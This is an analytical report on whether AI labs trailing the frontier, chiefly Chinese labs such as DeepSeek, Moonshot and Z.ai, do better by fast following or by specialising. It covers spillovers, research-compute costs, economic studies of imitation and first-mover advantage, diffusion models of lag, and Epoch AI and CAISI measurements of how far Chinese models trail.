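# Fast-follower strategies in frontier AI: matching the leading labs or specialising in one field

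## Two strategies for a lab that is behind

AI companies compete mainly on general-purpose models, each of which can write software, answer questions, do mathematics and operate other programs for a user. The frontier is the highest general capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. The term normally covers only models that the public can use, since the leading companies also have stronger ones that they haven't released. American firms have led at the frontier since 2023, and most of the firms trying to catch up are Chinese.

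A lab that is behind has two broad options. It can be a fast follower and try to match the leaders' general capability soon after they have shown what works. Or it can be a specialist and try to become the best in one field, such as speech or video, while accepting being behind elsewhere. Either kind of lab may hope to leapfrog, or overtake, the leader, overall or in its one field. The options differ in speed, cost and how well the results last once rivals respond. Chinese labs from 2023 to December 2026 are the main test of fast following.

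### The main labs

The American leaders are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay of November 2026, Dan Wang puts them six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. The Chinese developers that matter most are these:

- DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with a model called R1.
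- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the large Qwen family.
- Z.ai, also called Zhipu, has its roots in Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, of Shanghai, makes language models and a video generator, Hailuo.
- StepFun, a start-up also based in Shanghai, makes the Step models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models and chatbot.

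Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make up a model, so anyone can run or modify it. The American frontier models are closed, which means customers pay for access but can't see the parameters.

### How a frontier model is made, and who pays for the mistakes

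Training sets a model's parameters in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and code, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce each error. The resulting base model contains much knowledge but is poor at following instructions. Post-training shapes its skills and behaviour. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter report from Beijing, lists its usual methods: examples of good answers, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and practice in using software tools. Labs now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training rewards success, such as writing a program that passes its tests. OpenAI used this method to make o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before it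 answers.

A lab can produce a new flagship by post-training an existing model instead of training a new base model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3.

All of this requires compute, meaning the calculations used in training and the chips that perform them. The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a minority of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and that 9.6% of it went to final runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, machine-generated training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

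That split is the economic case for coming second, because the lab that goes first pays for failed experiments that a follower can skip. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leader tests twenty ideas at $10 million each, finds that three of them work, and spends $50 million on a final run. Its model has cost $250 million. A follower that learned which three ideas worked, and tested only those, would pay $80 million for the same result.

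The follower could learn which three through spillovers, the economists' term for knowledge that one firm pays for and others obtain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described the main channels in 2025: published papers, the technical documents that accompany a release, conversation with the model itself, and researchers hired from rivals. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough to start a well-aimed effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew the outline of its design but few of the details built RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, with an average score of about 80% against 90% on the field's standard contest.

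The newsletter AI Proem reports a more commercial explanation, heard in Beijing. A frontier lab pays perhaps $10 million for a set of expertly labelled training data, with exclusive use for a month or two. Chinese labs then buy a portion of the same data for $1–2 million. On this account, they are "a few months behind" more because of when they can buy the data than because they are less able at research. These are off-the-record anecdotes, and the newsletter also cites technical reports that show far more engineering work than this explanation allows for.

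There are good reasons to doubt that a follower can skip most of the experiments. If it could, final runs should take up a larger share of its research compute than of a leader's. Denain and Wu checked this against the accounts of two Chinese firms. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which fits, but 12.3% at Z.ai, which is close to OpenAI's. Excluding the Hailuo video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12% as well, although that adjustment somewhat understates it. Data from three companies, with wide error margins, are too limited to settle the question, but they do show that both followers still spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs. Following also takes time. Epoch AI observes that even a lab that instantly knew a rival's method would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime. Leaders also read followers'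 papers, and open-weight models are the easiest to study.

### Followers, specialists and mixtures

DeepSeek's R1 is the standard example of fast following. OpenAI showed o1 to the public in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model, about four months later, on January 20, 2025. Epoch AI roughly estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute. ElevenLabs, which became known for synthetic voices, is an example of a specialist. It competes on how natural its speech sounds and does not try to match GPT or Claude at mathematics.

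"Fast follow" is also used more loosely to describe a national strategy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses it for a Chinese plan to spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept somewhat weaker models in the meantime, and compete on applications. A country can follow that plan while each of its labs is trying hard to close the gap in models, so evidence about the national strategy does not necessarily apply to the labs' strategies, or the reverse.

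In practice the two strategies mix. A lab can avoid paying for pretraining by specialising on top of another lab's open-weight model. DeepSeek did something close to this when it trained several of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own R1 model, a practice loosely called distillation. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on a test of competition mathematics, against 97.3% for R1. On a test of graduate-level science it scored 33.8%, against 71.5%. The small model came much closer to R1 in a narrow skill than in broad knowledge, which is roughly what a specialist lab with little money would hope for.

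General followers may take the same shortcut. AI Proem's informants said that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were both based on DeepSeek's open releases. The newsletter could not verify this, and it cites an Nvidia document that describes K2.5 as the result of further pretraining on Moonshot's own base model.

A general model built to follow the leaders can also happen to lead in one field for a while. On release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat every other model on WebDev Arena, a contest in making attractive web pages, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. But it was still behind an OpenAI model seven months older on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Some labs pursue both strategies. MiniMax trains general language models and also sells Hailuo, a video generator that brought in 32.7% of its revenue in 2025. A team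 can also follow quickly within a speciality, as RoseTTAFold's did in protein structure prediction.

Some labs behind the frontier are not trying to catch up, and a cheap model that trails by half a year may be what its developer intended. Epoch AI suggests that some Chinese developers may be aiming for a different combination of capability and price. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also finds them competing on other dimensions, because of both industrial constraints and government policy.

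### Five yardsticks

The most common measure of a follower is its calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Epoch AI calculates this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. For any given day, it takes the best Chinese model and counts back to the last time the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. StanislavKrym gave a recent example in a reply to Abu Baker (2026) in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026, scored 162. GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on April 23, so the lag was six months.

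It is tempting to conclude that the leader could stop work for six months before losing its lead. That would be a different quantity, the catch-up time: how long the leader could stand still before the follower drew level. Imagine a leader that stands at 160 points on some index and has been gaining two points a month, and a follower that stands at 148. The leader was at 148 six months ago, so the calendar lag is six months. If the follower gains one point a month, it needs twelve months to reach 160. If it gains three, it needs four. In general, for a gap of *D* points and steady monthly gains of *L* for the leader and *F* for the follower,

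calendar lag = *D* / *L*, and catch-up time = *D* / *F*.

The two agree only when both labs improve at the same pace. The formula also makes the follower look somewhat better than it is, because part of *F* comes from the leader's discoveries, and if the leader stopped improving, the follower would soon have nothing new to copy.

Published estimates of catch-up time are rare because they require a forecast. Scaling01 made one in July 2026. Kimi K3's calendar lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, while Moonshot's trend implied that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after that model's announcement in April. Such figures depend heavily on the starting date, since the remaining wait from mid-July was only a little over five months.

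Neither measure accounts for how much a lab can do with the model it has. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times the compute, which allows more experiments and more working copies of each model, and that a few months of research matter much less.

The third measure is the cost of reaching a given level. People quoting this cost often confuse the final training run with the whole programme, though one can fall while the other rises. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Counting experiments, it probably took more to develop, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

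A lead is also temporary. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that people on social media called it a cut-price Opus. Such comments are weak evidence that the two models were equal. A week is also far too short for Z.ai to have copied the finished Opus, so the episode is better evidence of labs working in parallel than of imitation.

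Finally, a lab may reach a level of capability quickly and cheaply but still struggle to sell the result, because customers prefer the newest model or another follower has cut the price to almost nothing. Hailuo's one-third share of MiniMax's revenue shows that a strong position in one field can matter commercially even to a lab with general ambitions.

### The evidence and its weak points

Economic theory and the history of older industries explain when imitation is profitable, but shipbuilders and chipmakers could never train their products on the output of a rival's product, as AI labs can. Capability tests estimate how long followers take to catch up, though mostly on the kinds of task that tests contain. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is probably larger on real work, because developers train on test-like tasks and the big closed labs have more varied data and more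 customer feedback. Held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, reduce this problem but do not remove it.

Cost records are scarce. Denain and Wu could examine MiniMax and Z.ai only because both firms had to disclose their finances to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Experiments on copying tend to use small models, and much of what outsiders know about large-scale copying comes from companies that say they were copied. Anthropic, for example, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Controlled comparisons of specialised and general models best isolate the effect of specialising, but the general models in them are soon out of date.

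Case reports overrepresent successful companies, because few people write up the specialists that failed. Usage data depend heavily on which users are included. For example, Chinese models rank high on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, but Epoch AI cautions that most people who use Claude do not go through it. Statements by lab leaders and governments are some evidence of their intentions, but the speakers usually have investors, regulators or rivals in mind.

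## Economic theory and the record of older industries

### What imitation used to cost

Economists have long argued that cheap imitation discourages invention, since a firm gains little from a product that rivals can copy for much less than it cost to develop. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) were the first to measure the cost of imitation, using 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long (Mansfield, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*). For 14 of the products, no imitator had yet appeared, so the researchers relied on the innovating firm's own estimate.

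Individual products varied widely around those averages. For about half of them, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Mansfield attributes many of those cases to technical experience that the innovator had built up on related products and that rivals could not easily get. Patents mattered less. Firms with patented products estimated that the patent typically added 11% to the cost of copying, and rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

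A lab that spent $80 million to get what had cost a leader $250 million would have a cost ratio of 32%, in line with the cheaper cases in Mansfield's sample. His figures include the factory and the product launch, though, which an imitator mostly had to pay for itself. A lagging AI lab must likewise pay for its own chips, however much it knows about the leader's methods. Know-how probably leaks more easily in AI. Chemists could analyse a rival's drug, but the drug didn't help them run their own production line. An AI lab can train its model directly on the answers of a leader's model, which carry some of the skill the leader paid to develop.

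The products in the 1981 study also did not change while rivals copied them. Suppose a leading lab takes ten months to develop each new model, and a follower starts work on the day of release and needs 70% as long. The follower matches that model after seven months, but the leader releases a better one three months later. An imitation that would have fully succeeded in chemicals would therefore keep an AI lab near the front for only a few months.

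### Why pioneers often lose

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the theory and evidence on the benefits of entering a market first. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology through experience or by winning patent races, buy up scarce inputs before rivals arrive, and keep customers who would find it costly to switch. Late entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's spending and wait to see which technologies and products succeed. They can also enter when the technology changes abruptly, and an established firm may be slow to respond.

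Lieberman's later encyclopedia entry, *first mover advantage*, adds network effects, which arise when customers prefer the product that most others use. According to the entry, a technological lead is also hard to keep where progress is fast, because rivals have more chances to leapfrog the leader. This description fits AI well. The entry also notes that buying up scarce inputs seldom gives a large advantage. Compute may be an exception, since America has about nine times as much as China by Parrack's estimate, and a country cannot quickly build its own supply of advanced chips.

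Lieberman reports that experts mostly recommend fast following to established firms, which already have the marketing, distribution and manufacturing to overtake a pioneer once the market is growing. Start-ups lack those assets and may do better by opening a new market. On this advice, Alibaba and ByteDance should follow, while Moonshot and DeepSeek should look for a speciality, but Moonshot and DeepSeek followed too. Perhaps distribution matters less for AI models, since a start-up that publishes its model's parameters can reach developers everywhere without a sales force. The two start-ups may also have succeeded because their researchers were very good, and might have done well with either strategy. Lieberman warns of the same problem in the older studies, where firms may have chosen to go first because they were skilled.

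*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through published sources and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. It counted only the first firm to sell a product as the pioneer. Earlier studies had put pioneers' average market share at 29%, but they used PIMS, a large business database that covered only surviving firms and relied on firms to describe themselves. About 52% of those firms said they were pioneers. In Golder and Tellis's data, the firms that led the market in its early years had much more lasting success than the pioneers, and they had entered an average of 13 years later.

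Some followers were much quicker. Remington-Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computer in 1951, and IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955. The winners did not always imitate closely. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, give the example of Gillette, which overtook the pioneering razor company, Star, through a long series of its own innovations. In freeze-dried coffee, Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook Maxwell House's Maxim with a better market position.

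These studies are good evidence that a business can survive a late start. They are weaker evidence about whether a lab can catch up at the frontier, because they measure sales and survival, and a lab can win customers with a cheaper or easier-to-use model while remaining technically behind. The time scale also differs. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI showed o1, so it had very little time to learn from OpenAI's commercial mistakes.

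### When the laggard overtakes

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, proposed a mechanism by which a lagging country might overtake a leading one. In their model, producers get better at a technology by using it. The leading country has long experience with the old technology and pays high wages. When a new technology appears, it is at first less productive than the old one is in experienced hands, so the leader's firms have no reason to switch. A poorer country has less experience to give up, and its low wages let it make money from the new technology even in its early form. Its producers improve with practice, and if the new technology has more potential than the old, they eventually pass the leader. The leader's firms made no mistake by the standards of the time, because the old technology was cheaper for them.

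This mechanism doesn't describe frontier AI very well so far. It depends on the leader passing over the new technology, but OpenAI introduced reasoning models while it was the leader. According to Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI also spends most of its research compute on things other than final training runs, including experiments with new methods. Low wages help less in an industry whose main cost is chips. A closer parallel might be methods that save compute, since a lab short of chips has more reason to develop them than a lab with plenty. But if the lab publishes such a method, as Chinese labs often do, the leader can use it in its next model.

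*Technological Regimes, Catching-up and Leapfrogging* (Lee and Lim, 2001) compares how several South Korean industries caught up with foreign leaders. Makers of consumer electronics, personal computers and machine tools went through much the same stages as the leaders had, while makers of memory chips and cars skipped some. Hyundai, for example, developed a fuel-injected engine without first working through the older carburettor design. In mobile phones, Korean firms and a government institute created their own path by backing CDMA, a digital standard, when much of the industry was adopting other systems. They used technology from Qualcomm, an American company.

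Both departures from simply following the leader have counterparts in AI. A lab that builds on someone else's open-weight model skips pretraining, the most expensive stage. A specialist that opens a new field resembles the Korean phone makers and, like them, may depend on a leader's underlying technology. Lee and Lim thought that catching up was easier when the technology was developing in a predictable direction and outsiders had access to the knowledge. AI has met the first condition fairly well, since labs could expect larger training runs to produce better models. But South Korea is among the most successful cases of industrial catch-up, so a study of its industries cannot show how often the same strategies fail elsewhere.

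### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Training costs fall for everyone, but this may not favour whoever is behind, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They define compute efficiency as the model performance that a given investment in training can buy. It rises because chips perform the same number of calculations for less money, and because better algorithms need fewer calculations. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

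Higher efficiency has two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had earlier described for training data. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more labs can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. The access effect helps a lab with a small budget reach last year's frontier, while a lab with a large budget uses the same improvements to advance the frontier.

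Some arithmetic shows what this implies for the calendar lag. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and that algorithms for image recognition halved the compute they needed every nine months. Together, those rates mean that the same money went about 3.6 times as far each year. If two labs' budgets stay in a fixed ratio and both labs get all the improvements, then

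lag in years = log(budget ratio) / log(yearly gain in efficiency).

A lab with a tenth of the leader's budget would stay 1.8 years behind, even as the access effect keeps bringing old capabilities within its reach.

A ninefold difference in compute, like the one Parrack describes between the United States and China, would imply a lag of about 21 months, but the best Chinese model was six months behind in October 2026. The comparison is rough, since the ninefold figure covers whole countries and includes the compute that serves customers, and language models may have improved faster than image classifiers. Still, the gap between 21 months and six is large enough to suggest that followers benefit from more than the general fall in the compute needed for training, and spillovers from the leaders are the obvious explanation.

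Pilz and colleagues describe several factors that could change the result. Leaders have historically increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best algorithms secret, which widens the gap. Others catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left leaders little to gain from further progress. A leader that loses its technical advantage may still keep its customers through scale or network effects. Where models compete directly, as in financial trading, even a slight edge may bring most of the rewards.

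### A follower that learns from the leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes spillovers explicitly. The paper examines how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI, so it models how the country behind catches up. In the model, part of the follower's monthly progress comes from its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its AI systems become more useful to its researchers. The rest comes from diffusion, the knowledge it picks up from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month.

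The following simplified version leaves out the growth in compute and the help that AI gives to research. The leader advances by *g* points a month. The follower advances by *r* points through its own research, plus a fraction *d* of the gap *G*. Each month, therefore, the gap changes by

*g* − *r* − *dG*.

When the gap is small, diffusion brings in little and the leader pulls away. When it is large, there is a great deal to learn and the follower gains. If the leader's pace is faster than the follower's own research, the gap settles where the two sides balance, at *G* = (*g* − *r*) / *d*. Dividing by the leader's pace gives the steady lag in months:

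calendar lag = (1 − *r*/*g*) / *d*.

Suppose that diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month and that the follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's progress. The lag is then 0.5 / 0.1, or five months. If the leader's pace doubles and the follower's own research does not speed up, the lag rises towards 7.5 months. The lag never exceeds ten months, however fast the leader goes, because a wider gap also gives the follower more to learn.

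In this simplified model, the measured lag first falls from 5 months to about 4.2, then rises to 7.5. It returns to 5 about seven months after the leader speeds up. The lag falls at first because the follower starts to learn more as soon as the gap widens, while the calendar lag still compares its progress with the leader's slower period. An analyst who saw the lag shrink for a few months might conclude that the follower was catching up when the leader had just accelerated.

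Diffusion alone can never put a follower ahead, because it slows as the follower gets closer and stops when the two are level. If the leader halted and the follower did no research of its own, a diffusion rate of 10% a month would halve the gap about every seven months without ever closing it. To overtake a leader that is still advancing, the follower has to progress faster through its own research than the leader does. In the full model, Gan sets the follower's own research at only about 13% of the leader's full speed at equal capability. The leader could then cut the share of its compute used for research from 50% to less than 1% and stay ahead.

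Gan shows that a leader that stops advancing stays ahead for longer than the lag suggests, because diffusion weakens as the gap closes. In the simplified version with a steady lag, the catch-up time is log(*g*/*r*) / *d* (natural log), which is 6.9 months for the follower with a five-month lag.

A lag on its own does not show how much of a follower's progress is its own work. All three of these imaginary followers are six months behind:

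| Part of the gap closed by diffusion each month | Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's pace | Calendar lag | Catch-up time if the leader halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 6 months | 7.1 months |
| 10% | 40% | 6 months | 9.2 months |
| 15% | 10% | 6 months | 15.4 months |

Gan's own figures fall between the middle row and the last. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan chose these numbers, rather than measuring them, to reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, and calls the result an illustrative scenario. The lag and catch-up time are themselves judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. In a constant-speed version of the model with the same 12-month catch-up time, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is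 eight.

Training on the leader's outputs would raise *d* in this model, which could shorten the lag a great deal. If *d* were 20% a month, the first follower would be 2.5 months behind instead of five. The follower would still need its own research, and using compute to copy would leave less for experiments. Suppose copying raised *d* from 10% to 15% but cut the follower's own research from a half to a quarter of the leader's pace. The lag would still be five months, but the follower would depend more on the leader, and would need 9.2 months instead of 6.9 to catch up if the leader halted.

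The same equation can describe a single field in which a specialist leads and a general lab follows, and it gives no reason to expect a narrow lead to last longer than a broad one. If the general lab can learn from the specialist's product at 10% a month, the specialist's steady lead cannot exceed ten months either. The lead can be longer if it comes from something that rivals can't see in the product, such as private recordings or customers' records, because *d* is then lower.

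The model has two weaknesses. It assumes that only followers learn from leaders, although American labs can read Chinese papers and study open-weight models. It also assumes that progress is much smoother than it really is. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examined the history of records in nine areas, including 385 AI tasks, superconductors and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, new records came in bursts separated by long plateaus, and the longer an area had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take. Yin and Wang attribute this pattern to a mix of occasional radical changes and many small refinements. Plateaus make the calendar lag hard to interpret. If a leader has not improved for eight months and is just above a follower's level, the lag is more than eight months, even though one small improvement by the follower would reduce it to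 zero.

### Can a small budget be enough?

Researchers at MIT have argued that models from labs with modest budgets, which they call "meek" models, will eventually perform about as well as those from the richest labs, because extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains. A brief from the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises the original argument (MIT IDE, 2026). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is true. It compares a lab that spends a constant amount on training with one whose spending grows exponentially, assuming both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

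They start from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the compute used to train it. In one widely used version, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. As an example with invented rates, suppose shared progress makes a fixed budget go four times as far each year, and the rich lab also quadruples its spending each year. The small lab, on a fixed budget, then halves its error about every 3.2 years, and the rich lab about every 1.6 years.

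| Years from the start | Small lab's error | Rich lab's error | Difference | Small lab's calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 1.6 years |
| 6.5 | 25 | 6 | 19 | 3.2 years |
| 13 | 6 | 0.4 | 6 | 6.5 years |

The difference in error grows for about three years and then shrinks towards zero, as the theory predicts, but the calendar lag keeps growing. The follower converges only in the sense that falling further behind matters less and less, without ever catching up. The assumption that spending quadruples every year can't hold for long, since it would multiply spending by 67 million in 13 years. Fogelson and colleagues accept that investment may slow if revenue does not keep pace, in which case the compute gap itself might shrink.

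Whether the small lab's remaining disadvantage matters depends on what customers value. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the two labs converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On measures without an upper limit they usually don't, unless the measure rises extremely slowly with compute. The same two models can therefore differ fairly little on one measure and a lot on another. If one model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the other on 0.1%, and a single mistake ruins a task, they complete about 90% and 99% of ten-step tasks. But the longest task that each completes half the time is about 69 steps for the first and 693 for the second.

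This result implies that a low-cost follower has good prospects where quality has a practical ceiling, since its model will eventually be close enough for most customers. A specialist in such a field should expect rivals to approach the same ceiling, and will then have to compete on price or on how hard it is for customers to leave. In fields where longer and harder tasks keep bringing in more money, the labs with the most compute can maintain an advantage. Fogelson and colleagues add that even in a field with a ceiling, followers would suffer if only the best model wins the contract, since a close second would earn nothing.

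Everything above assumes that improvements in efficiency reach everyone, which Fogelson and colleagues call a simplification. A leader may keep some discoveries to itself. They argue that convergence would still happen eventually as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether, but it could take much longer. Other discoveries may be public but of little use to a small lab. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested known improvements on small language models and separated those that help at any size from those that help mainly with a lot of compute. Combined, the first kind had the same effect as using up to 3.5 times as much compute. The second kind made the smallest models worse and had close to no net effect as the models got larger. If many important improvements are of the second kind, reading the leaders' papers will not help a poor lab as much as the convergence argument assumes.

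Open-weight models and distillation help followers by letting them offer capabilities they could not afford to train themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that when a leader releases its parameters, others can get around the investment barrier entirely. Distillation gets around part of it, mainly in narrow skills, as DeepSeek's smallest Qwen model showed.

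## Measurements of how far Chinese labs trail

In the longest series of measurements, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and that the best Chinese model has trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This roughly fits the idea that if followers learn steadily from leaders, their lag should stabilise, even while the leaders spend far more.

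The 14-month lag almost certainly refers to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Chinese labs matched later American models much sooner. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored 139 in January 2025, five points above the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. Some Chinese accounts describe a sharper narrowing of the gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who puts China two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind afterwards. Both estimates fall outside the range of lags in Epoch AI's series, which runs from four to 14 months.

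### How one release can halve the lag

A single release can change the lag by months, which the average doesn't show. In November 2025 the best Chinese models on Epoch AI's index were one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and Moonshot's new Kimi K2 Thinking, both just under 146. Epoch AI treats scores within a point of each other as equal. OpenAI's o3, released on April 16, had beaten both models by more than a point, so by the end of November the lag had grown to about seven and a half months. On December 1 DeepSeek released V3.2, which scored 146.5, within a point of o3 and of Grok 4, a slightly stronger model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The lag was now measured from OpenAI's August 7 release of GPT-5, so it fell to under four months.

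An improvement of 0.7 points halved the lag. V3.2's score ranges from 143 to 152 within its margin of error, so it is not clear that V3.2 was better than the Qwen model.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Until a better Chinese model is released, the lag grows by a day every day. If a follower releases a model every six months and is five months behind on each release day, its lag climbs from five months to 11 before the next release brings it back down, and averages eight. A launch-day estimate would be three months lower than an average over the whole period, although both would be correct.

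Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones for the period since January 2026. This is nearly a measure of how far Chinese labs trail, because the best open-weight models on its index were Chinese. They lagged by an average of four months and eight points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so points and months evidently don't convert at a fixed rate. The gap sounds much smaller in months than when described as the difference between those two models. Mozilla also reported a four-month lag, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

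### The US government's eight-month estimate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, runs Chinese models itself instead of relying on their developers' figures. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1.

The size of the gap varied widely by field. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, K2 Thinking scored 89.3%, against 90.2% for the best American model in the comparison. It came first on one set of competition mathematics problems. On Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, it scored 40%, while GPT-5, released three months earlier, scored 73.5%. R1, an earlier Chinese model, had scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro and 16.7% on Cybench. MMLU-Pro alone would therefore have shown almost no gap in 2025 and almost no Chinese progress.

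For its best-known estimate, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, however, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out only two months earlier.

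### How CAISI turns test results into one score

CAISI uses a simple form of item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an ability *θ* and every task *j* has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

CAISI collected results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks and estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best explained them. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it.

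The formula is simpler when written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so the stronger model's odds are better by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the test, scored 1260. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5 has 10^(460/400), or about 14 times, the odds of success. What this means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

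| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's predicted chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The two models look nearly equal on easy tasks, but only GPT-5.5 is very useful on hard ones. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the factor is between 11 and 18, and the 93% in the middle row could be between 92% and 95%.

CAISI converted the gap in scores into months by plotting the scores against release dates and drawing a trend line through each country's frontier models. The American line ran about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

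### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI's choice of tests is open to question because it is an agency of a government that competes with China. But it committed to the list before seeing the results, so it could not have picked tests because V4 did badly on them. CAISI also chose to weight the five fields equally, which makes cyber and abstract reasoning, two of V4's weak fields, worth 40% of the total. The cyber score is less reliable than the others because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest. scaling01 objects to hand-picked weights in general, though that criticism was about a different index.

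A single score also hides differences between fields. V4 stands 199 points below Opus 4.6, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus should succeed about 76% of the time. But V4 did better than Opus on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science questions, so the 199-point gap matters little when choosing a model for mathematics.

A more technical weakness is that CAISI's formula assumes every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Epoch AI also uses item response theory, but it estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability, so a benchmark that barely distinguishes between models counts for less. CAISI says it preferred the simpler version because it was easy to use and predicted results well.

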